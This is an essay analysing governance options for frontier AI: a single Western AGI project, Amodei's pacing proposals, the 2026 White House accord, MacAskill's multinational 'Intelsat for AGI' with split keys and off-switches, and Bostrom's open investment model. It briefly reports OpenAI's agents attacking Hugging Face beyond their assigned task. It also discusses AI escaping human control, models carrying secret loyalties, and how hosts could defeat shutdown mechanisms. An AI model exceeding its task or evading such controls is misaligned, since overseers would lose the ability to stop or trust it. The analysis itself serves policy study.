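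Two weeks later, Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who call it a rough research note. They later wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden. In the note, "Western" mostly means American, and development counts as centralised only if one project does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Several companies that each need official permission to train a model would still count as several projects.

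A merger would have larger benefits if the developers were spread over several countries, because governments find it harder to restrain a race across borders. Such a merger would also concentrate power more, and governments would be less likely to agree to it.

### Racing between Western companies

A single project would have no Western rival, so it would have less reason to rush its safety work. Hadshar and Davidson accept this argument but think the benefit may be modest. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation might slow separate companies enough to remove much of the danger.

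Competition can also make AI safer. Rival companies have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's models. They may publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which good practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

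This is his recollection, and he admits that a company is best able to get others to follow its example when it is ahead, which also speeds up the whole field. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, while its safety standards remain far too low. If that is right, and regulation also fails, a merger would do much more good than Hadshar and Davidson expect.

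### Racing with China

A single project could pool every company's chips and might reach AGI sooner than any one company. If that gave the United States a longer lead over China, the country could pause for safety work at the most dangerous point and still stay ahead.

Merging American companies into one project would increase the American lead only if China did not speed up as much. If separate American companies would need 36 months to reach AGI and China would need 48, the lead would be 12 months. A merger might cut the American time to 30 months but alarm China into pooling its own chips and finishing in 40. The lead would then shrink to 10 months, and both countries would have less time for safety research.

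Hadshar and Davidson describe other ways a merger could backfire. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A president who had merged the companies to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how much a merger would speed up AI development, because it built an industry almost from nothing instead of combining competitors.

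A merger would be more attractive if China lacked the chips to respond, or if the American companies combined unusually smoothly. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race would intensify.

### Protecting the model weights

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably the best protection the American government can provide. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one well-guarded project. If they could instead attack three companies, with a one-in-three chance of success at each, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The three companies would be as safe as the single project only if each cut its chance of theft to about 21%.

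Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could secure several companies, by protecting them directly or by requiring them to meet strict standards. They see no reason in principle why it couldn't, but say they are not security experts. They also expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, its extra staff and buildings would give attackers more ways in. A merger would not by itself close any foreign data centres, so the risk of theft there would remain.

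Better security would probably do more to stop terrorists and other less capable thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal after a merger. Stopping the less capable thieves would still help considerably against biological weapons.

### What a monopoly would do to everyone else's power

Merging Western AGI developers into a single project would remove the competitors that now limit what any one developer can do. The project would have more resources than any company, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose any abuses. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI. Companies offer powerful models at low prices because their customers can go elsewhere, but a monopoly could keep its best models for itself.

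The project would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president could pay closer attention to one project than to five companies. A coup would be easier to prepare and harder to detect. Even if the project's leaders had good intentions, the rest of the world would depend on their goodwill, and they would answer to fewer people.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. In the version Hadshar and Davidson describe in most detail, the project would only pre-train models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Other rules could stop the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a monopoly doesn't have to serve its customers to survive, as a company in a competitive market does. It would serve them only because a policy required it, and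 its managers or the government could later drop that policy. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that came close to solving this problem.

A merger would add less harm if power over AI were going to concentrate anyway. Some people support a merger because they think a single project is inevitable, either because training costs keep rising or because the leader's AI will improve itself until no one can catch up. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, but the government would have to be willing to confront what might be the country's most powerful company.

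### Why they lean against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good. They expect the benefits to be small or doubtful, but think a merger would create an extreme concentration of power that could lead to a permanent dictatorship.

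That judgement depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for even a modest gain in safety. If AI systems took power for themselves, it would hardly matter how many companies had built them. Hadshar and Davidson have not modelled this trade-off, and they list it among the ways they could be wrong.

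They also thought that regulating the race between Western companies was fairly feasible. Two years later, that looks optimistic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that American AI legislation had largely stalled. This makes a future with several projects look more dangerous, but it hardly supports having the same government run a single project, because, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, both arrangements need a competent government to work well.

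They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This seems right, but it is of limited use to officials who must choose an arrangement before they know whether they will get a good or bad version of it.

### Each project as another chance of disaster

The most serious objection to having several projects is that each one adds another chance of building a dangerous AI. Suppose five projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project.

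The calculation assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many safe systems exist. That is plausible if attack is easier than defence. For example, releasing a pathogen takes less work than vaccinating everyone. The result also depends on what the projects have in common and how they affect one another.

| Assumption about the five projects | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
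|---|---|
| Each has an independent 5% chance | 23% |
| Each has a 5% chance, including a 3% chance of a flaw that would make all five fail | 13% |
| The whole 5% comes from a flaw that would make all five fail | 5% |
| Racing raises each project's independent chance to 10% | 41% |
| Competition on safety cuts each project's independent chance to 1% | 5% |
| Each has an independent 5% chance, but the others contain four failures out of five | 5% |

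Developers use similar methods, so their projects probably share some flaws. The more of the risk comes from shared flaws, the less each extra project adds to the total risk. But for five competing projects to match the single project's 5% in the table, competition would have to cut each project's risk to about a fifth, or the other projects would have to contain about 80% of failures.

More projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe. If each had an independent 10% chance of discovering a reliable method, five would have a 41% chance of finding at least one. The others would then have to adopt the method, and the company that found it might prefer to keep it secret because it is valuable. A careful project could also help by publishing good evidence that ordinary training produces dangerous AI, which would put pressure on everyone else. Such help seems more likely while AI is still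 weak enough for people to learn from its failures. Once an AI could design a weapon that nobody could defend against, the careful projects might have no time to help.

The argument depends on the number of dangerous systems, which does not necessarily fall when there are fewer companies. A single project that built five generations of AI, each with an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, would run the same 23% risk. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a public body could instead govern several projects, for example by limiting how often anyone trains a much more capable model. Critics reply that this much control over training would amount to centralisation. It would centralise the decision to train, but each company would keep its own weights, staff and customers.

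### Amodei's plan to slow down

By autumn 2026 the main debate was about this weaker kind of centralisation. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had persuaded him. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, going well beyond the task they had been given. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

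1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian states, above all China, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

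Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. This is some evidence for a race to the top, though it is much easier to make a promise than to accept a delay.

The second step soon faced a challenge under competition law. A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down, which could harm their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had written in his essay that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to hold back better products, and it offers no obvious way to tell a safety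 agreement from a cartel when the companies write the terms themselves.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). President Trump rejected a slowdown.

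### The White House accord and the proposed law

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, including in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee makes sure that managers fix any problems.

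Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold their first board committee meetings by then.

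These measures would let more people notice a problem, but the people with power to act on it would still be part of the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when companies choose their own auditors.

Amodei called for binding rules on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Under his proposal, officials following set procedures could stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). After a large advance, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could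 extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait and has moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January.

On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms but not a start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic.

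Other critics want much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes some AI law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### Talks with China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

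According to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US and Chinese presidents agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to keep AI under human control.

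None of these arrangements limits what either country can train or gives either country power over the other's projects. They require far less than the 1946 atomic plan did, which may be why both governments could accept them. A warning channel would still be useful if a model escaped from a data centre or someone stole its weights.

### Whether a slowdown puts control in fewer hands

The measures under discussion would strengthen quite different people.

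| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has promised to | Outside evaluators, who could observe and report |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on 31 December | Company boards and the auditors the companies hire |
| Limits agreed among companies | Proposed, and already the subject of a lawsuit | The leaders of a few companies |
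| Official power to block training | Proposed | A regulator |
| US–China dialogue | Begun | Neither government |

An official who can stop a company from training a model cannot use that power to run the model. Each developer would still have its own weights and staff, and could refuse an improper request or expose a rival that accepted one. Control would therefore remain much more dispersed than if the developers merged into a single project.

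The main danger is selective blocking. A regulator that stopped four companies and let a fifth continue would in effect have created a single leading project. This worry is plausible because the Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order in a private letter to one company. Published limits that apply to every developer, with a right of appeal to a court, would make favouritism harder.

An agreement among the companies alone would be worse in this respect, because a few chief executives would decide how capable everyone's AI could be and the people affected would have no vote. The agreement would at least be public, and any member could leave it. Embedded evaluators could check that members kept their promises, and their access to the training process would give them a better chance of finding a secret loyalty.

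Slowing only the leaders would let other developers catch up, which would weaken a small group's hold on the technology. But it would also give more people access to models that can help with biological weapons before safety work had advanced as far as planned. A slowdown that also bound the followers would avoid this, but it would protect the leaders' position.

Better security can also concentrate control inside a company. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computer clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. This makes the models harder to steal, but it may also reduce the number of employees who can see how they behave. Davidson and colleagues warned that narrower access inside a company could help someone plotting to seize power. Giving evaluators access to the restricted clusters would partly solve this problem.

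### Konwinski's case for a research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, says people too readily accept that safety requires concentrated control. He agrees that advanced AI could help people develop biological weapons. But he objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may do frontier AI research, and writes that good intentions "are not a governance system". Anthropic secretly limited what Fable 5 would do for some researchers, and he thinks its deeper mistake was to assume that the decision was its own to make.

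Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions, and he thinks AI needs the same scrutiny. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. Scientists could then work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He does not want openness regardless of the consequences, nor does he expect the commons to match the biggest companies' budgets. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards methods the companies had overlooked.

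A well-funded commons would let many more independent experts test a company's claims, which neither the accord nor a merger would do. The comparison with aviation is weaker for biology, because investigators can learn from one crash before the next, while a single engineered pathogen could kill people around the world. Someone would still have to decide which scientists could use a model that helps design viruses, and Konwinski does not say who. The commons could let most of its members study how such a model was trained and whether it had hidden loyalties, while keeping the model's most dangerous biological abilities switched off.

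## Intelsat for AGI, a project owned by several governments

If the Western AI developers merged and the American government owned the result, a single president might control the most capable AI in the world. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes that several governments own and oversee the project together. He calls the idea "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, and describes it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

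MacAskill presents the design as tentative work in progress that he does not plan to continue. He is sure that many of the details are wrong, but he included them, along with a draft treaty, to give readers something specific to criticise.

### The original Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites. It could have built a global network alone, according to MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). American officials preferred a joint system, mainly to win over developing countries. They also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving mostly rich countries.

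In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with foreign partners. Communications companies and the general public each held half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed temporary agreements that set up Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed them, and other companies competed to build them.

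Members provided the capital, and their votes depended on their investment and their expected use of the system. The estimates of use were based on international telephone traffic but also included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5%.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, though, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5% to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

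The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, and over the next six years COMSAT gave up its management role. American negotiators had expected to lose influence later and thought this a fair exchange for making the early technical choices. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969, and the rival Soviet system stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its member governments privatised it in 2001.

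This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a valuable technology it could have kept to itself. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because joining Intelsat gave no member a share of American military power. Armies that wanted secure satellite links built their own. An AGI could do office work, but it could also plan military campaigns, break into computers and design weapons. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that these military uses make sharing harder, and suggest keeping the membership small.

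### Nine founders and a ban on outside training

Nine governments would found the AGI project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have companies that the chip industry depends on. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, because he wants China to be willing to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

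Each founder would invest in proportion to its share of the equity.

| Holder | Share of the equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Only if a country holds it |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. It would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so even India would get only about 1% of the project. A country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

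Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit for outside training at 10²⁷ operations, more than 25 times what Meta used for its largest Llama model in 2024. To exceed it, a developer would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The project could change the limit as training methods improved. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends that such a project restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting.

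The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a large lead would let the developers slow down or stop at dangerous moments.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 would also have spread its nuclear plants among countries, but without giving any country a decisive share.

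Under the treaty, the project's models must not be able to help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as making new biological weapons, and nobody should realistically be able to alter them so that they can. Developers can try to meet that standard with filters and monitoring when people use a model through an online service. The standard is much harder to meet once someone else has the weights, because that person can retrain the model to do what it used to refuse.

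### Why governments might agree

The United States would get help paying for the project. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would also get priority access to chips, and foreign researchers might be more willing to work on a project their own governments partly controlled.

The allies could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as several European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill wants them to form a coalition before talking to Washington. He admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. The threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

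The allies' alternative is an American project in which they have no share. European governments faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when they considered building a rival satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best terms they could get.

### Who can outvote whom

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its constitution, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

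If all the equity counts towards the total, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders together have 15, so all nine could just pass a measure with 67%. If the eight hold equal shares, about 1.9 points each, one refusal would reduce the total to 65.1%, and the measure would need votes from countries that joined later. The United States could block anything, because everyone else together has at most 48%. Any four of the other founders could also block a major decision, because only five of the nine would be in favour.

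The result is different if the total excludes non-voting equity. Companies can buy some or all of the 23%, but they cannot vote with it. Countries in good standing that never join might also have no votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

| What happens to the non-voting equity | Points that count | American share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All equity counts | 100 | 52% |
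| Companies buy 11.5 points, which don't count | 88.5 | 58.8% |
| Companies buy all 23 points, which don't count | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies buy 12 points, and neither these nor the 10 points for countries in good standing count | 78 | 66.7% |
| Companies buy all 23 points, and neither these nor the 10 points count | 67 | 77.6% |

In the last three cases, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes. It could also have two-thirds on the project's first day, before any of the 23% is sold, if unsold equity doesn't count.

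The six-founder requirement would still stop the United States from acting alone. But it appears only in MacAskill's description of the plan, while his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the treaty's wording, one government might be able to rewrite the AI's constitution, or the treaty itself, because of how the shares were counted.

Counting all the equity would prevent this, but the companies' shares would count as votes against every major decision. If companies held all 23 points, governments with little more than 10 points could block a measure. That threshold is reasonable for deploying a new model, but it could be dangerous if members urgently needed to change a rule.

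Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any attempt to enforce them against itself, however the shares were counted. Because the other founders would need protection that did not depend on votes, the plan also includes shared custody of the weights and off-switches.

### Splitting a key among nine governments

The project would encrypt its model weights, if technically feasible, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this in a footnote.

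For example, suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person who holds the secret picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of the three one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing about the number, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

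If six of the nine founders are needed, the line becomes a curve whose equation includes powers of x up to x⁵. It takes six points to determine such a curve. Each founder would hold one point, and any of the 84 possible groups of six could recover the secret number. Computers do the calculation with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that someone with only five points learns nothing about the secret number.

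The secret number would be the key to the encrypted weights. The key is short, while the weights of a large model take up terabytes, so it is simpler to split the key than the model. A thief would have to steal points from six governments, and the project could still decrypt the weights if it lost three of the nine points.

Six allies could also recover the key without the United States. If they had the encrypted weights as well, they could run the model in their own data centres against American wishes. An American president would probably insist that recovering the key always require the United States, which the designers could arrange by splitting the key differently.

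A more serious problem is that the founders must decrypt the weights to use them, because nobody can yet run a large model at a practical speed while its weights stay encrypted. Once six founders have released the key, the machines hold an unencrypted copy, and whoever operates them may be able to copy it and run the model without the other founders. The company that trains the model may be able to copy the weights even earlier, before they are encrypted.

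As with Stargate UAE, chips that hide the decrypted weights from their operator would make copying them harder but not impossible. Half of the project's machines would be in the United States, where American agencies would have plenty of time and expertise to break that protection.

Splitting the key would therefore work best for a model in storage, such as one the members had judged too dangerous to use. It would do much less to stop a host government from taking a model that ran in its territory every day.

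Shared custody might also fail because too many people are involved. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader doubted that a project with many member countries could stop the technology from spreading. The reply was that members could receive encrypted pieces of the weights, whereas the original Intelsat shared all its technical information. Governments inside the project would also have less reason to build their own AI. Both points are sensible, but each new member still adds staff whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

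### Off-switches that a host could disable

The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. MacAskill's main worry is that the United States would wait until the project had built AGI and then take full control of the machines.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests data centres that keep running only while they receive signed messages from enough countries. If the host cuts the connection, the messages stop and the machines shut down. A switch that worked by sending a "stop" signal would be easy to defeat, because the host could cut the connection before the signal arrived.

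The designers would have to choose how many messages to require. If the machines needed at least four of nine, any six countries could stop them by staying silent, because only three messages would arrive. If they needed all nine, any one government could stop them, and so could a hacker who disabled one ministry's system.

The host could still attack the equipment that checks the messages, since it would be on the host's territory. Its engineers could try to replace the component that verifies signatures or alter the chips to ignore it. Tamper-resistant hardware could slow them down, and foreign staff at the site might notice and warn their governments. An off-switch of this kind is more useful against a sudden seizure than against a host that has spent years preparing.

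MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept shared switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A government could easily destroy chips on its own territory, but to destroy those it owned in the United States, it would still need a switch that the Americans might disable.

If the United States broke the agreement and every ally shut down its own data centres, the Americans would keep about half of the project's computing power. Half the chips could still support training runs 1.5 to five times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, since the project's runs were to be three to ten times as large. The allies would also have banned frontier training at home and might have no comparable developers left. The United States would therefore start the resulting race well ahead, whereas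 the 1946 plan expected a seizure to start a fairly even one.

### Why several governments might be safer than one

MacAskill still thinks shared control would make a dictatorship by one country less likely. Each member would fear being dominated by the others and would demand checks before joining. He also expects few leaders of democracies to want to become dictators. A single country could happen to have such a leader, but a coalition would abuse its power only if several leaders were willing to do so together.

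A companion note, *AGI and World Government*, illustrates this with a very simple model. Forethought assumes a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If a coalition turns autocratic only when *n* leaders all want it to, and their impulses are independent, the chance that it does so is 0.2 to the power *n*. With four leaders, the chance is 0.16%.

This probably makes a coalition look much safer than it would be, because leaders influence one another and face similar political pressures. If there were a 5% chance that the same authoritarian movement would capture all four governments, the total risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the model's figure. An ally that did not want a dictatorship might also go along with an American president who did, because it relied on American troops for its defence.

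Which decisions need the allies' consent matters even more. If the rule about founders applies, a major decision needs the cooperation of at least six governments, but every other decision needs only one. An American president would control the project's daily operations through the 52% vote and might be able to install loyal managers without asking anyone.

MacAskill accepts this because he thinks giving allies a say in only a few decisions would secure most of the benefit. One of these decisions is the content of the AI's constitution, which under the draft treaty should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the AI reliably followed that rule, American managers could do much less harm with it. But nobody can yet guarantee that it would, and the managers would be well placed to add the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe.

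### A monopoly that could become a world government

The strongest protection against one country's dictatorship could also give the project power over everyone outside it. Forethought explains in *AGI and World Government* how this might happen without anyone planning it:

1. The project's board decides what its AGI should do when the written rules are unclear, and so controls the behaviour of that system and its successors.
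2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence.
3. The project gains such a large advantage that it could automate most of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence.
4. The board can then choose whether to share power or keep it.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. If progress were slower, or if the project needed outside companies to build chips and factories, other countries would have time to catch up or bargain. Forethought thinks extremely fast progress is possible but does not claim to know how fast it would be.

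A private company would be the least likely to rule in this way, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A single government would be harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or cut off its supply of chip machinery. A coalition would be even harder to stop, because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside to resist it. By that reasoning, adding governments to the project makes rule by one of them less likely but rule by the group more likely.

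If a world government emerges, Forethought would prefer it to be the coalition, because the coalition's members could oppose one another. It also prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. A world body might also be more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries that the note cites, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

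The survey gives some reason for caution, but the multiplication is unconvincing. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. Someone in the other 91% might reasonably object to having no vote, even if the arrangement represented far more people than a dictatorship would. MacAskill calls the small membership unjust to most of the world but defends it as possibly the only way to get any international control.

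The voting shares would be fixed because a country with AGI might be able to multiply its population, perhaps with digital people, and outvote everyone else. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner, so that the shares are not fixed forever.

Intelsat's members also replaced their temporary agreements, but they had all expected American dominance to decline. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States may be less willing to give up influence if AGI makes it more dominant. The AGI treaty sets a deadline for new terms, but changing it takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any terms it disliked. After five years with a superintelligence, it might be able to block them permanently.

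### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes developing AGI in companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. In the fullest version, a single American company develops it. Rival powers such as China could invest, perhaps up to 20% each, which would give them slightly less reason to race or to sabotage the project. Another version keeps several competing companies, and Bostrom does not choose between the versions.

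The host government could still regulate the company or stop it from deploying a model, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force out foreign shareholders. To back up the promise, the company could put some of its data centres and model weights abroad, where foreign governments could seize them as a last resort. Bostrom also expects wealthy and powerful investors in many countries to defend their own property.

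He argues that this would be fairer than a US national project, which would shut out the 95.8% of people who are not American. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score 0.96.

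Both figures describe extreme inequality, and votes could be even more concentrated than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share carries one vote, and each share in a special class for founders and other key parties carries 1,000. With one special share for every 1,000 ordinary ones, the special shareholders would have half of the votes and about 0.1% of the profits. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and wants voting rights to be widely held. But Elon Musk already controls SpaceX with shares that carry only ten votes each.

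The plan's great advantage is that it needs no treaty, and parts of it already exist, such as Abu Dhabi's stakes in American AI companies. Its weakest part is the American promise to leave the company alone. Foreign shareholders could do nothing when the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its models. Moving data centres abroad would not have helped, because the company would still have had to obey American law.

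Bostrom thinks his plan would be quicker to set up than Intelsat for AGI and would need less public money. He concedes that an agreement between governments might seem more legitimate. Other countries might also prefer it because most of the tax on an American company's profits would go to the United States.

### An allied partnership led by Washington

A more modest proposal would keep the allies but drop the formal votes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper on four possible AI institutions, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) describes a partnership in which the American government, its allies and private companies share the cost of frontier training.

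Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. The main data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The partnership could send the weights of finished models to licensed companies or agencies in member countries, under monitoring similar to that for nuclear fuel.

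The partnership would start with one pilot project and grow only if that worked. Chipmakers could then sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them to nobody else until the next generation was ready. Private developers would either join or build smaller models, even without a law against training large ones.

China and other rivals would stay out because of the risk of espionage. Belfield hopes a joint project would still frighten them less than a national one, since it would be hard to persuade several allies to keep quiet about a planned surprise attack. The partnership could share some test results with rivals and perhaps let them inspect its sites.

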